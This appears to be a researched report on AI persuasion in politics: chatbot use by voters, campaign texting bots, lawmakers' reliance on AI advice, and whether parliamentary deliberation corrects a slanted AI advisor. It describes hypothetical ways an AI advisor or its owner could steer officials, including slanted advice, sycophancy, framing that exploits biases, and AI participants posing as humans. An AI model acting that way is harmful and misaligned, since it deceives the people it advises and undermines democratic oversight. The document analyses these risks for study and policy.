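A smaller increase had already occurred during the primaries. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* used public data from April and May 2026. Politics was the main subject of about 0.5% of US conversations in that data, about the same share as home furnishing. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20% relative to 22 states that voted later. Only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half produced an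 explanation.

Data from other chatbots show a similar pattern, though the people sampled don't represent users in general. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) covers 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 that users had agreed to release or had shared publicly. About 3.9% had political content, under a broad definition that included dealing with government offices. Users mostly wanted information or help with a draft or document, and seldom stated an opinion. When the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, Americans did not start using chatbots for politics much more often, but those who did use them became more opinionated and more extreme.

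Researchers disagree about who these users are likely to be. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged people, whose views are hardest to change. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, expect chatbots to reach people who would never fill in a traditional online voting guide. Users of those guides tend to be young, educated and already interested in politics. Both views could be right at different times, if politically engaged people ask chatbots about politics all year and are joined by everyone else on Election Day.

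Advice could improve the choices of those less informed voters. Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate change and had it recommend a party to each. For a slim majority, it picked a party closer to their views on those issues than the one they had voted for, and the benefit was greater among people with little political interest or formal education. In just over 10% of cases, the recommendation was a worse match.

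The errors, however, favored some parties over others. Gemini recommended the AfD, a far-right party, about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula that matched voters to parties using experts' ratings. Gemini hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. The formula is an imperfect benchmark because voters choose parties for more reasons than three issues. But if many people followed such advice, one model's unexplained bias could shift votes without any campaign or company intending it.

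### AI outreach in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns can use AI to start conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI". His campaign still used chatbots to text voters, which he described as probably its most complicated decision. Campaigns give these chatbots approved material and instructions, and can use them to hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

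Some campaign texting bots are trained to sound like the candidate. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), campaigns also use what voters tell the bots to shape later messages. One supplier, Aaron Sheeks of the AI platform Akillion, described the product as "a trained AI employee" that can answer questions about police reform, education or taxes. Some people in the political texting business expect AI to revolutionise campaigning, while others regard political texts as a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

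This outreach resembles the overt conversations in the experiments more than the stealth ones, since a text from a campaign has an obvious purpose. It removes the limit on how many conversations a campaign can start, because software doesn't need volunteers. At an assumed 5,000 a day, a campaign could start 500,000 conversations in 100 days, enough to contact 5% of an electorate of ten million. But a recipient who replies "stop" counts towards the 5,000 without having had anything like the nine-minute exchange that moved opinion in the *Science* experiments.

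Recruitment for the eight-week experiment suggests how hard it is to get people's attention. Velez and colleagues offered money and a free AI service, but fewer than one in a thousand of the people they emailed enrolled. Many probably never saw the message, and joining a study for months takes more commitment than answering a text. Still, a campaign that needs 5% of voters would have to achieve a rate more than fifty times as high.

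### The dispute over real elections

The case for calm rests on this scarcity of attention. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and getting someone's attention is the difficult one. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional campaign methods.

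In a referendum with ten million voters and a result of 51 to 49, the losing side needs just over 100,000 people to switch. At those prices, AI would cut the cost of persuading them from about $10 million to between $4.8 million and $7.5 million. That saving is useful to a campaign, but it's much smaller than one would expect from the near-zero cost of generating the text, because most of the money goes on finding people who will listen.

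Velez and colleagues similarly argue that experiments that pay people to talk with a chatbot probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to argue about politics. A company that wanted a large effect would have to argue openly, which regulators could address more easily and customers might resent.

People who worry more about AI persuasion can accept all of this. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election, and that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots in more areas of their lives. The Election Day figures support the second point. If political use keeps growing, a low exposure rate measured in 2026 will soon be out of date.

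AI's effect on an electorate may also depend on who controls the technology. Hackenburg and colleagues, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*, concluded from their contest between AI and expert humans that it remains open "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use AI's ability to persuade. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, adds that declining to make choices about this is itself a choice. If a developer let its models argue for only one side, rival campaigns would no longer cancel each other out.

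The sceptics have the better evidence about large, well-known contests. Exposure is low, most voters have already made up their minds, both sides have money, and AI persuasion could not overturn even a three-point lead under most of the assumptions above. Their argument is weaker for judicial races and obscure ballot measures, where voters are more likely to ask for advice and there may be no rival campaign to correct a slanted answer.

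A small number of votes can also decide an election. If a judge leads by 400 votes, 201 voters switching to the opponent would reverse the result. At the prices Simon cites, persuading them would cost about $10,000 to $15,000 with AI and about $20,000 without it, so such races were already cheap to influence before chatbots existed.

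## Are lawmakers and officials more exposed than voters, or better protected?

Voters seldom ask a chatbot how to vote, but many people who work in government consult one every day. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, and published the results in April 2026. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, six in ten used AI at least daily, and 27% said it informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. The shares for experts and web searches were similar.

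The 27% is an uncertain measure of influence. Much daily use is clerical, and 40% of respondents named writing and editing as a main use. But 42% named background research on policies, and someone who starts from an AI's summary may not notice how much it shaped their final view. Daily use also differs by party, with 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats using AI every day, so a biased advisor would reach a larger share of one party.

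### Who in government uses AI, and for what

Elected members may use AI less than their staff do. For *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) spoke to more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who had rarely or never used it. They included the chairs of two powerful Senate committees, Roger Wicker of Armed Services ("Heavens no") and James Risch of Foreign Relations. This wasn't a random sample, and other members are heavy users, such as Senator John Hickenlooper, 74, who said "I use it for everything!" Several of those who said they didn't use AI had still come across it by accident in the summaries that search engines now put above their results.

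A member who never opens a chatbot can also depend on people who do. In The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Republican aide says that a congressional subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. Every member then heard those witnesses, whether or not they had used the tool. Both chambers have approved several chatbots for official work, and the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, about half of which are in use.

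House guidance forbids staff to enter constituents' personal details into AI tools or to let AI finalise legislation, but most of the staff who spoke to the Post didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement. One AI-written summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill reached the public record with the words "Claude responded" still in it. Anna Paulina Luna, the member responsible, was unembarrassed and said that "most staff use it."

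For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Nicholas Decker ran the Congressional Record and the text of all proposed bills since January 2023 through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classed about 3% of floor speeches as largely AI-written, and 26% of the written remarks that members add to the record, many of which are congratulations and tributes. The AI-written texts were more socially progressive than other texts by members of the same party, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. Decker found no such difference in substantive bills.

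That is mildly reassuring about legislation, but the analysis is preliminary and the work of one researcher, who used Claude to score the ideology of the texts and has withdrawn one result because of a statistical error. Decker suspects that the progressive tilt comes partly from the style of the models and partly from which remarks members leave to AI. Pangram also detects only text that AI wrote, so it would miss AI's influence on a member who asks a chatbot whether rent caps work, believes the answer and writes the bill unaided.

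The same detector flagged up to 20% of what Canadian MPs say on the floor of the House of Commons, according to a report by The Economist cited in The Canadian Press's *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026). Some MPs flatly denied using AI for their statements, but Conservative MP Sandra Cobena thought everyone was using it.

About 2,100 people in the European Parliament, or 20% of the staff, use AI every day. Committee chairs have complained of a surge in amendments, some of which cite laws that don't exist. Stanciuc (2026), in *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*, describes Parliament's response, an internal service called EPGenAI Hub that gives members and staff access to models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. The service is meant to stop people pasting draft laws into public chatbots.

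Several national governments have also built their own tools. AlgorithmWatch describes Switzerland's GovGPT, which runs on an open model from Meta, and Britain's Redbox, which had more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. By October the British government was winding Redbox down, partly because departments could get Copilot's chat service free. These registers and announcements show which tools officials have, but they rarely show what officials ask them.

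Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, is an example of why this is hard to find out. He told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. He dictates unsorted ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and starts again, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. The ministry may count this as private use, but he can hardly keep those thoughts out of his official decisions.

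The British government released ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, after a request by *New Scientist*. Kyle had asked which podcasts to appear on, but also why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, a question within his department's policy area. The government rejected later requests for more prompts as "vexatious".

### What nobody has shown about the tariffs

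The most famous claim that a chatbot made policy concerns the tariffs the Trump administration announced in April 2025, and it is one of the least certain. The tariffs were high even for some very poor countries that rarely buy American goods. Observers worked out the formula behind the figures and found that several chatbots suggested the same one when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch calls the connection "admittedly unprovable".

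The match is weak evidence because the formula is simple. An official could have arrived at it without help, and the chatbots could have learned it from the same economic commentary the official had read. Even if someone in the administration did ask a chatbot, this would not be a case of manipulation, since the chatbots warned that the formula was extremely simplistic and carried risks.

There is better evidence for a less dramatic case, in which nobody had to persuade officials of anything. Tech Policy Press describes how US government staff gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a grant to a whaling museum that wanted to be inclusive, and one for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, because the event had affected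 Black civil rights. The staff's question was so broad that almost any mention of race could count, and ChatGPT gave them a long list of positive answers that looked like analysis.

### Asking about the decision itself

Officials also encounter AI influence differently from voters. The stealth chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested could bring up basic income only when it fit the conversation, whereas an official drafting options on rent caps asks about rent caps directly. For example, while working on a housing bill that passed in 2026, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up family homes. The Post gives no sign that the answer was slanted, but a slanted one would have reached someone writing the law. The side experiment in which Velez and colleagues had people discuss the slanted topic itself is therefore closer to how officials use AI than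 their stealth test is.

The timing also differs, because an official tends to ask for advice while a decision is pending, when the advice's effect has little time to fade. The official then tends to copy parts of the answer into a memo or a draft. That text persists, so its list of options may still frame the discussion after the official has forgotten where the list came from.

Someone who wants to exploit this can often predict what officials will ask, because parliaments publish their agendas. An interest group could publish many web pages about an obscure clause that few others have written about, so that search-based advisors find them. AI companies could slant the advice directly, and they have a motive because the lawmakers who use their products also regulate them. There is no evidence that any company has done this with advice on AI regulation, but a lawmaker who asks a chatbot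 about that subject is relying on a company with a stake in the answer.

### What experiments on politicians and officials show

No published experiment appears to have given elected politicians or civil servants a manipulative AI advisor and measured its effect on their decisions. Fisher and colleagues gave participants partisan chatbots and a budget task that resembled an official's work, but did not recruit officials. The nearest evidence comes from studies of officials who receive advice from an algorithm, and of politicians who interpret information without AI.

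The OECD warns that civil servants who use AI to design policy may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and calls for more research. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for this bias in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They gave participants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert and compared how readily people followed it. In two experiments with citizens and a third with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, they found no evidence that people deferred more to the algorithm.

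Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits what one already believes. The 904 citizens they tested were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They suggest that the civil servants were more alert because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to handle childcare benefits.

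Officials who follow an AI as often as they follow an expert would count as showing no automation bias in these experiments, but they can still be misled when the AI is wrong and sounds like an expert. Senator Tommy Tuberville, who asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid, told the Post that it was like being able to "talk to an expert", though he accepted that it might not be completely correct. The experiments also used a single prediction, while a chatbot can answer objections and offer further reasons.

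Politicians' own convictions may protect them from some advice. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports survey experiments in which 954 Danish politicians interpreted figures comparing public and private providers of a service. Their existing attitudes biased their interpretations, and more evidence strengthened this bias, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

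In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, conversations with more factual claims tended to persuade the public more. If the Danish pattern also holds in conversation, an AI that presents a committed politician with many contrary facts may achieve little. Advice that agrees with the politician would meet much less resistance. For convinced partisans, sycophancy may therefore be a greater danger than being persuaded to change sides. It would not change their votes, but it could keep them from noticing that a policy they favour is failing. The Danish finding also provides little evidence about the many technical decisions on which a member has no prior view to defend.

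Political experience also does not seem to remove ordinary errors of judgement. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their choices with those of people outside politics. The politicians were at least as prone to the errors tested as the others. They were more inclined to persist with a course of action because they had already invested in it, and to favour a policy when it was presented as the status quo. Describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses also strongly affected the risks they would take.

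An advisor could use each of these tendencies without stating anything false. It could emphasize the money already spent on a failing rail project, or present a rent cap as the existing policy rather than as one option among several. None of these three studies tested such advice from an AI. Together they give little reason to assume that politicians are harder to mislead than voters, and some reason to think that the most effective way to mislead each group would differ.

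### Expertise, staff and parties

Knowing about an issue gave members of the public some protection against AI persuasion, relative to human persuasion, and legislators know far more than most people about the subjects they specialise in. But a member of the housing committee also votes on fisheries and pensions. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* suggests that this matters most when a model's argument is plausible but inaccurate. Across 15 Romanian proposals, the three strongest models in the study scored above 4.6 out of 5 for how closely their reasoning matched the official justification. They did well on routine bills, such as those that put EU directives into national law, but invented plausible reasons for politically unusual ones. One of the three, Claude Haiku 4.5, was better at naming the right kind of argument than at getting details such as article numbers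 right. A specialist would catch a wrong article number that a colleague from another committee would miss because the argument seemed competent.

Politicians have long dealt with advisers who know more than they do. They can check a human adviser's track record and affiliations, and an adviser who misleads them risks losing the job. They can't inspect an AI model's training data or what its developers rewarded, and the model's biases may change with the next version. Developers still have some reason to protect their reputation, since a parliament can stop using their product, but only if somebody notices the problem.

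That job falls mainly to staff, and some of them are overloaded. The House Office of Legislative Counsel turns members' ideas into legal text. An adviser quoted in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) says the office spends longer repairing AI-drafted bills than it would writing them from scratch. In the two-year Congress that ended in January 2025, the office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments. With its current 78 attorneys, that comes to more than 300 documents each per year, or over one per working day. The number of attorneys has grown by 59% since the Congress of 2019–2020, but their average experience has fallen by 22%. They can correct a faulty cross-reference, but it is not their task to judge whether a bill's policy rests on slanted advice.

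Some legislators have no such office. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, told the Post that she uses AI for policy research, speeches and writing legislation. AI may well improve such members' decisions overall, because they would often have no research without it. But the lack of staff also makes a bad answer harder to catch.

The civil service normally controls what reaches the minister. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, points out that chatbots weaken that control. A minister who can question a chatbot may be better informed and better able to challenge officials, but may also become too attached to superficial talking points, which makes it harder for officials to give good advice. The outcome probably depends on whether the minister shows officials the chatbot's answer and lets them dispute it.

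Party discipline protects lawmakers' votes from manipulation more than it protects their opinions. If a chatbot convinces a government backbencher that a bill is harmful, the member may still vote for it because the party requires it. But discipline also gives whoever sets the party line control over many votes, so persuading a minister or a party's housing spokesperson could change the votes of a hundred members who never saw the chatbot's advice.

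Shared tools can have a similar effect, because a hidden slant in a service bought for a whole institution reaches government and opposition alike. AlgorithmWatch warns that officials may appear to agree only because their chatbots gave them similar answers, especially if they all phrase their questions in similar ways. An institution that runs its own platform can at least inspect the system prompt and compare several models, as the European Parliament's choice of four suppliers would allow. Simple filters help less. The House version of Copilot refuses to criticise parties or politicians, but it could still give a one-sided summary of the evidence on rent caps.

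### A backbencher, a committee chair and a head of government

These protections differ with a politician's position, and so does the reward for getting past them.

| | Backbencher | Committee chair | Head of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other advice | A small staff and party briefings | Committee staff and expert witnesses | Ministers, the civil service and intelligence agencies |
| Effect of one changed mind | One vote, if the party allows it | Can change which bills and witnesses the committee hears | Can settle the matter |
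| Main check | The votes of other members | Committee members and party leaders | Cabinet, legislature and courts, if the decision goes through them |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that biased advice changes any politician's decision one time in ten, and that one vote in fifty is close enough for a single member to decide it. Misleading one backbencher then changes the outcome of 0.2% of votes, while misleading a leader who decides alone changes 10% of decisions, fifty times as many. If the leader's advisers catch half of the errors, the figure falls to 5%, still 25 times the backbencher's. A manipulator could therefore justify much more effort on the leader. A campaign has little reason to spend more than about a hundred dollars to win over one voter, but a company with a billion dollars at stake in a regulation could afford to spend millions to influence one minister.

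A committee chair falls between the two but may be an easier target than a leader. Chairs often decide which bills get a hearing, and a bill that never gets one may die without a recorded vote. Few people would ask what advice led the chair not to hold one. Wicker and Risch don't use AI themselves, so it can't manipulate them directly, but it could still influence them through the staff who propose witnesses and draft questions.

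Heads of government have access to the best human advice, but they can ignore all of it. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *Time* report that Donald Trump spent hours questioning Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, when Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025. The United States was then attacking boats that Trump said were smuggling drugs from Venezuela, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if it captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. The following month Trump ordered the mission to seize Maduro, and people celebrated in the streets.

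The account doesn't show that Grok influenced the decision, because it rests on unnamed officials, Trump had already chosen a military campaign, and other advisors may have told him the same thing. It also doesn't show manipulation, since the prediction seems to have been reasonable. But it does show how few safeguards such a conversation has. The president plainly preferred one answer to his question, and the product's owner, who was visiting, had interests of his own. Officials said that Trump thought afterward that Grok was ingenious. Correctly predicting that some people would celebrate is a poor test of an advisor, but it may lead a user to trust the next answer more.

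Members of Congress who wanted to examine the president's conversations with chatbots first had to ask the White House to preserve them. Two senior Democrats demanded this in October 2026, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump’s ...* (2026). Reporters had earlier asked Trump how he used AI, and he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that."

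*Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) reports that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, publicly shared an answer from Google's Gemini to support his side of a political dispute. Opposition politicians objected, and his office replied that he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions. Citing a chatbot as an authority is a dubious way to win an argument, but Lee's opponents could check the answer because he published it. If leaders conclude from this episode that disclosure brings only trouble, they will have a reason to keep their conversations with chatbots private.

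Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, was asked about Lee's case and doubted there is any simple way to monitor whether a leader uses AI well. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) argues that the more powerful people are, the more important it is that they work within a network that holds their power to account. She adds that a chatbot's answer may not have come from the sources it lists, though people can still check whether those sources support the answer.

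Some of a leader's decisions go through more of that network than others. A budget has to pass a legislature, where opponents have weeks to find a false figure. A military order can take effect within hours, before anyone outside the room knows that the leader consulted a chatbot.

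## Does group discussion correct a misleading AI advisor or spread its influence?

Weeks of debate over a budget give legislators time to find a false figure, but also to repeat it to one another until nobody remembers its source. Špecián argues that discussion is more likely to correct such errors than to spread them. In the assembly he models, AI advisors replace the usual human experts. Each member consults an AI advisor separately, and no AI takes part in the debate and vote that follow.

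### Why Špecián trusts assemblies

Members consult the AI separately so that they can form their own views first. Expert reports and hearings currently reach everyone at once, and they can harden party divisions on politicised subjects. Few representatives have their own expert teams, and lobbyists may offer selective evidence. Each member can ask an AI advisor questions based on their own experience and interests. Forming views independently guards against groupthink and information cascades, in which people follow those who spoke first despite having private information that points the other way.

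Members then question the advice in discussion. A member who tells the chamber that a rent cap halved the supply of flats in another city must justify the figure if a colleague challenges it. Špecián expects such challenges to expose invented facts and methods that nobody can explain. They can also reveal value judgements. An advisor might judge rent caps only by how many new flats developers build, and ignore what existing tenants pay. Once a colleague asks why new building should matter most, the assembly can decide that for itself. Bills also go through several rounds of scrutiny and amendment, so members may catch an error they missed earlier.

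Špecián expects the remaining errors to be mostly random. Voting can filter out random errors, but only if members' errors differ from one another. He also cites suggestive evidence that politicians deliberate better than ordinary citizens. For these reasons, he expects less manipulation in assemblies than in general elections.

Špecián doesn't regard these defences as complete. Parliaments have little time and strong party divisions, and deliberation in them rarely reaches its full potential. The flaws of AI advisors may also be harder to counter than those of human experts, because nobody can trace why a model gave a particular answer. He accepts that they "may yet breach democracy's defenses". His argument is conceptual, and he calls for experiments in simulated assemblies.

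### Separate conversations with the same advisor

Consulting an AI in private keeps members from copying one another, but they can still all copy the AI. Suppose 120 members of a 200-seat assembly ask the same system about rent caps, and it gives each of them the same invented statistic. When they meet, a member who doubted the figure hears a dozen colleagues repeat it. They seem to confirm it, although they all got it from the same system.

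Copies of one model tend to give similar initial answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, 2026) had people and AI agents describe an abstract shape. Before anyone had seen a partner's answer, the agents' descriptions resembled one another far more than the people's did. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' common training.

When independent advisors agree, people have good reason to trust them. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave participants panels of AI advisors for tasks such as predicting a person's income. When all five members of a panel agreed, they were usually right, and participants did well by agreeing with them. Agreement among 120 copies of one slanted advisor would look just as convincing but add no evidence.

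Members will ask the AI advisor different questions, and its sycophancy will make the answers vary more. This extra variety reflects members' hopes rather than their knowledge, so each side enters the debate with new support for the position it already held.

Discussion can also give too much weight to what everyone has heard. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) lists biased information sharing and premature consensus among the recurring failures of group decisions. Information sharing is biased when a group spends its time on facts that most members already know and neglects those that only one member knows. An advisor that most of the assembly uses strongly influences which facts are widely known. The one member who has read the original housing study then has to interrupt a conversation in which everyone else seems well informed.

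People can keep more of their independence by reaching a judgement before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining separately made human and AI judgements improves accuracy. In Špecián's procedure, by contrast, the AI speaks to members before they have committed to a position.

### Can colleagues recognise a bad reason?

Asking for reasons helps only if people can tell good ones from bad ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested individuals with an AI that was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. They therefore rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice, which shows a limited ability to tell the two apart.

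Presenting the advice more fully did not improve this ability. People agreed more often whether the advice was right or wrong, so acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but successful rejection of incorrect advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. A richer display differs from a spoken argument, but this result is a reason not to assume that more explanation makes errors easier to see.

Groups might do better than individuals, because one person can see what another missed. *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) gave 46 students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot that answered 13 correctly and 6 incorrectly. The first nine answers were all correct, to build trust. Twenty-two students worked alone with the chatbot, and the rest formed six groups of four. The error rates and the students' own reports suggested that groups relied less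 on the AI than individuals did, and discussion with peers seemed to help performance more than the AI did.

A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw each defendant's profile and a prediction from COMPAS, an algorithm several US states have used. Some decided alone, while others discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed. Groups followed the algorithm more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were not significantly more accurate.

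In the chat logs, members used the algorithm's prediction as a starting point and, when they disagreed, as a tiebreaker, which may explain this result. An AI's answer could likewise settle a dispute in an evenly divided committee without anyone examining it. Groups whose members had more varied styles of thinking relied on the algorithm less, but they were not more accurate either.

The two experiments may have had different results because their tasks differed. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody in a chatroom can prove that a defendant will reoffend. Political advice includes both kinds of question. A colleague can look up a law that an AI cited and find that it doesn't exist, but can't look up what a rent cap will do to the local housing market in five years. Discussion should therefore be better at catching fabricated references than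 slanted forecasts. This explanation is tentative, since Natali and colleagues had only six groups, and COMPAS gives only a prediction, which nobody can question further.

Evidence from real decisions is encouraging but indirect. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which child protection teams used an algorithm successfully. The researchers think deciding in teams may have contributed, but could not directly compare teams with individuals.

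Experiments with small groups may also understate a parliament's ability to catch false claims. Suppose each person independently has a 2% chance of recognising that a statistic is false. The chance that at least one person recognises this is about 6% in a group of three, 18% in a committee of ten and 98% in an assembly of 200. This is the best argument for Špecián's view, but it assumes that somebody states the figure aloud, that whoever spots the error speaks up, and that the others believe the correction.

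Group discussion may not correct misleading claims that members never repeat aloud. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, the AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. A member who had such a conversation about rent caps might repeat two or three of them in a speech. Colleagues can question those, but the claims the member doesn't mention can still decide the member's vote. Colleagues also can't challenge the advisor's omission of evidence if they don't know that evidence exists.

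### When deliberation corrects bias and when it doesn't

Deliberative polls are the best-known evidence that discussion can reduce polarisation. The polls that *DeliberationBench* draws on narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Špecián also cites research in which deliberation reduced psychological biases.

However, participants in the polls also get balanced briefings and question experts, and citizens' assemblies such as Ireland's hear from a range of experts before reaching conclusions. The results therefore show what discussion can do when participants start from good information. In Špecián's procedure, the AI advisor supplies that information, so a misleading advisor would mean that participants start from misleading information.

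A slanted AI advisor may have the most influence before formal discussion, when it would be talking to members as they gather information and reflect. Research reviewed in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that members of citizens' juries changed their attitudes more during that stage than during formal discussion.

Discussion seems to have little effect on biases that most people in the room share. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes three foreign-policy experiments that Joshua Kertzer and colleagues published in 2022. One tested whether people accept more risk when options are described as lives lost instead of lives saved, another whether they infer hostile intent from a costly military incident, and the third whether they reject a proposal because an adversary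 wrote it. Participants decided alone, in groups of equals, or in groups where advisers informed a leader who had the final say. Neither kind of group significantly reduced the biases.

These tasks were political but involved no AI. An AI advisor could still exploit the same biases without saying anything false. If it describes a peace plan mainly as the enemy's idea, a group whose members all distrust the enemy may discuss the plan without noticing the framing. If the slant favours one party, that party's opponents are more likely to notice it because they have a reason to look for it.

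When nobody objects, discussion can increase the AI advisor's effect. In the earlier example of a 200-member assembly, 12 members switched sides after consulting an AI, and discussion brought six of them back. If each of the 12 instead convinces one colleague who never used the advisor, *c* becomes −1 and 24 votes switch. A 105 to 95 majority then becomes an 81 to 119 defeat.

### An AI that prepares members for discussion

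Špecián's advisor speaks to members one at a time and stays out of the debate. The experiment by Li and colleagues follows a similar order, though its AI asked questions instead of giving advice. It covered three US political issues: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and letting police use live facial recognition in public.

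The 1,173 participants first read a neutral summary of one policy. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that helped them explain their views, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without an AI, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in 391 groups of three.

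An AI model scored the discussions on a standard index of quality, and the researchers checked a sample of the scores by hand. The index covers how well people justify their claims, whether they respect the other side, and whether they look for agreement, but not whether their claims are true. Groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups, enough to put about 62% of them above the median control group. Writing without an AI produced no detectable improvement.

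The benefit came from groups with both supporters and opponents of the policy, where the difference was 0.38. In the 88 groups where nobody started on the opposing side, the chatbot made no difference and discussion was worse overall. The preparation seems to have helped only when group members disagreed.

People who used the chatbot changed their minds earlier. During the seven minutes, 13.8% of them switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral, compared with 6.4% of the control group, who watched the video. The control group then moved more during the discussion. By the end, opinions had moved in the same direction and by almost the same amount in every condition (0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale). Discussion also made opinions within each group more similar, most of all in groups that had used the chatbot.

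Li and colleagues conclude that their chatbot did not systematically steer anyone. That is reassuring about an AI instructed to stay neutral and leave people to look up facts themselves, but it doesn't show that discussion would undo the effect of one with a hidden aim. Everyone in a group had also prepared the same way, whereas a direct test of Špecián's argument would give a slanted advisor to some members and then have them debate colleagues who had not used it.

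### An AI that takes part

An AI that takes part in a discussion can influence people who never chose to consult it. Chen and colleagues studied this in groups of 24 that included 0, 3, 8, 12 or 18 AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, randomly paired participants described the same abstract shape, saw each other's descriptions, and received a score for how similar the descriptions were. The task was not political and had no correct answer.

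Adding three agents helped the group agree, with final descriptions 8% more similar than in the all-human group. The agents seemed to adapt to the people more than the people adapted to them. Agreement fell by 23% with eight agents and by 14.5% with twelve. It recovered with 18 agents, but in those groups the people were adopting the agents' way of describing the shape. Human groups tended to see a figure, such as a sitting rabbit, while the groups with 18 agents listed triangles and squares.

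The agents had no instructions to persuade anyone. They began with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did, so the people moved towards them. Even in groups where they made up a third of the members, agents accounted for about 61% of the final shared vocabulary by the researchers' measure. When the researchers told the agents to keep their own wording, agreement weakened but the agents' influence on the ideas underlying it grew.

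At first, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI, but in groups with 18 agents this reluctance disappeared or even reversed. People in these groups also agreed less with the final description than people in groups with three agents. Chen and colleagues interpret this as conformity, since people went along with a description that had become normal in the group without being convinced by it.

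Describing a shape is very different from writing a law, and no parliament has 18 AI members for every six humans. The result is more relevant to online consultations, where a campaign could enter many AI participants under human names. Something similar could also happen in a chamber with no AI participants. If a third of a committee's members read out text from the same chatbot, their colleagues would hear similar phrases from many people, and would have less reason to resist them because the speakers were human.

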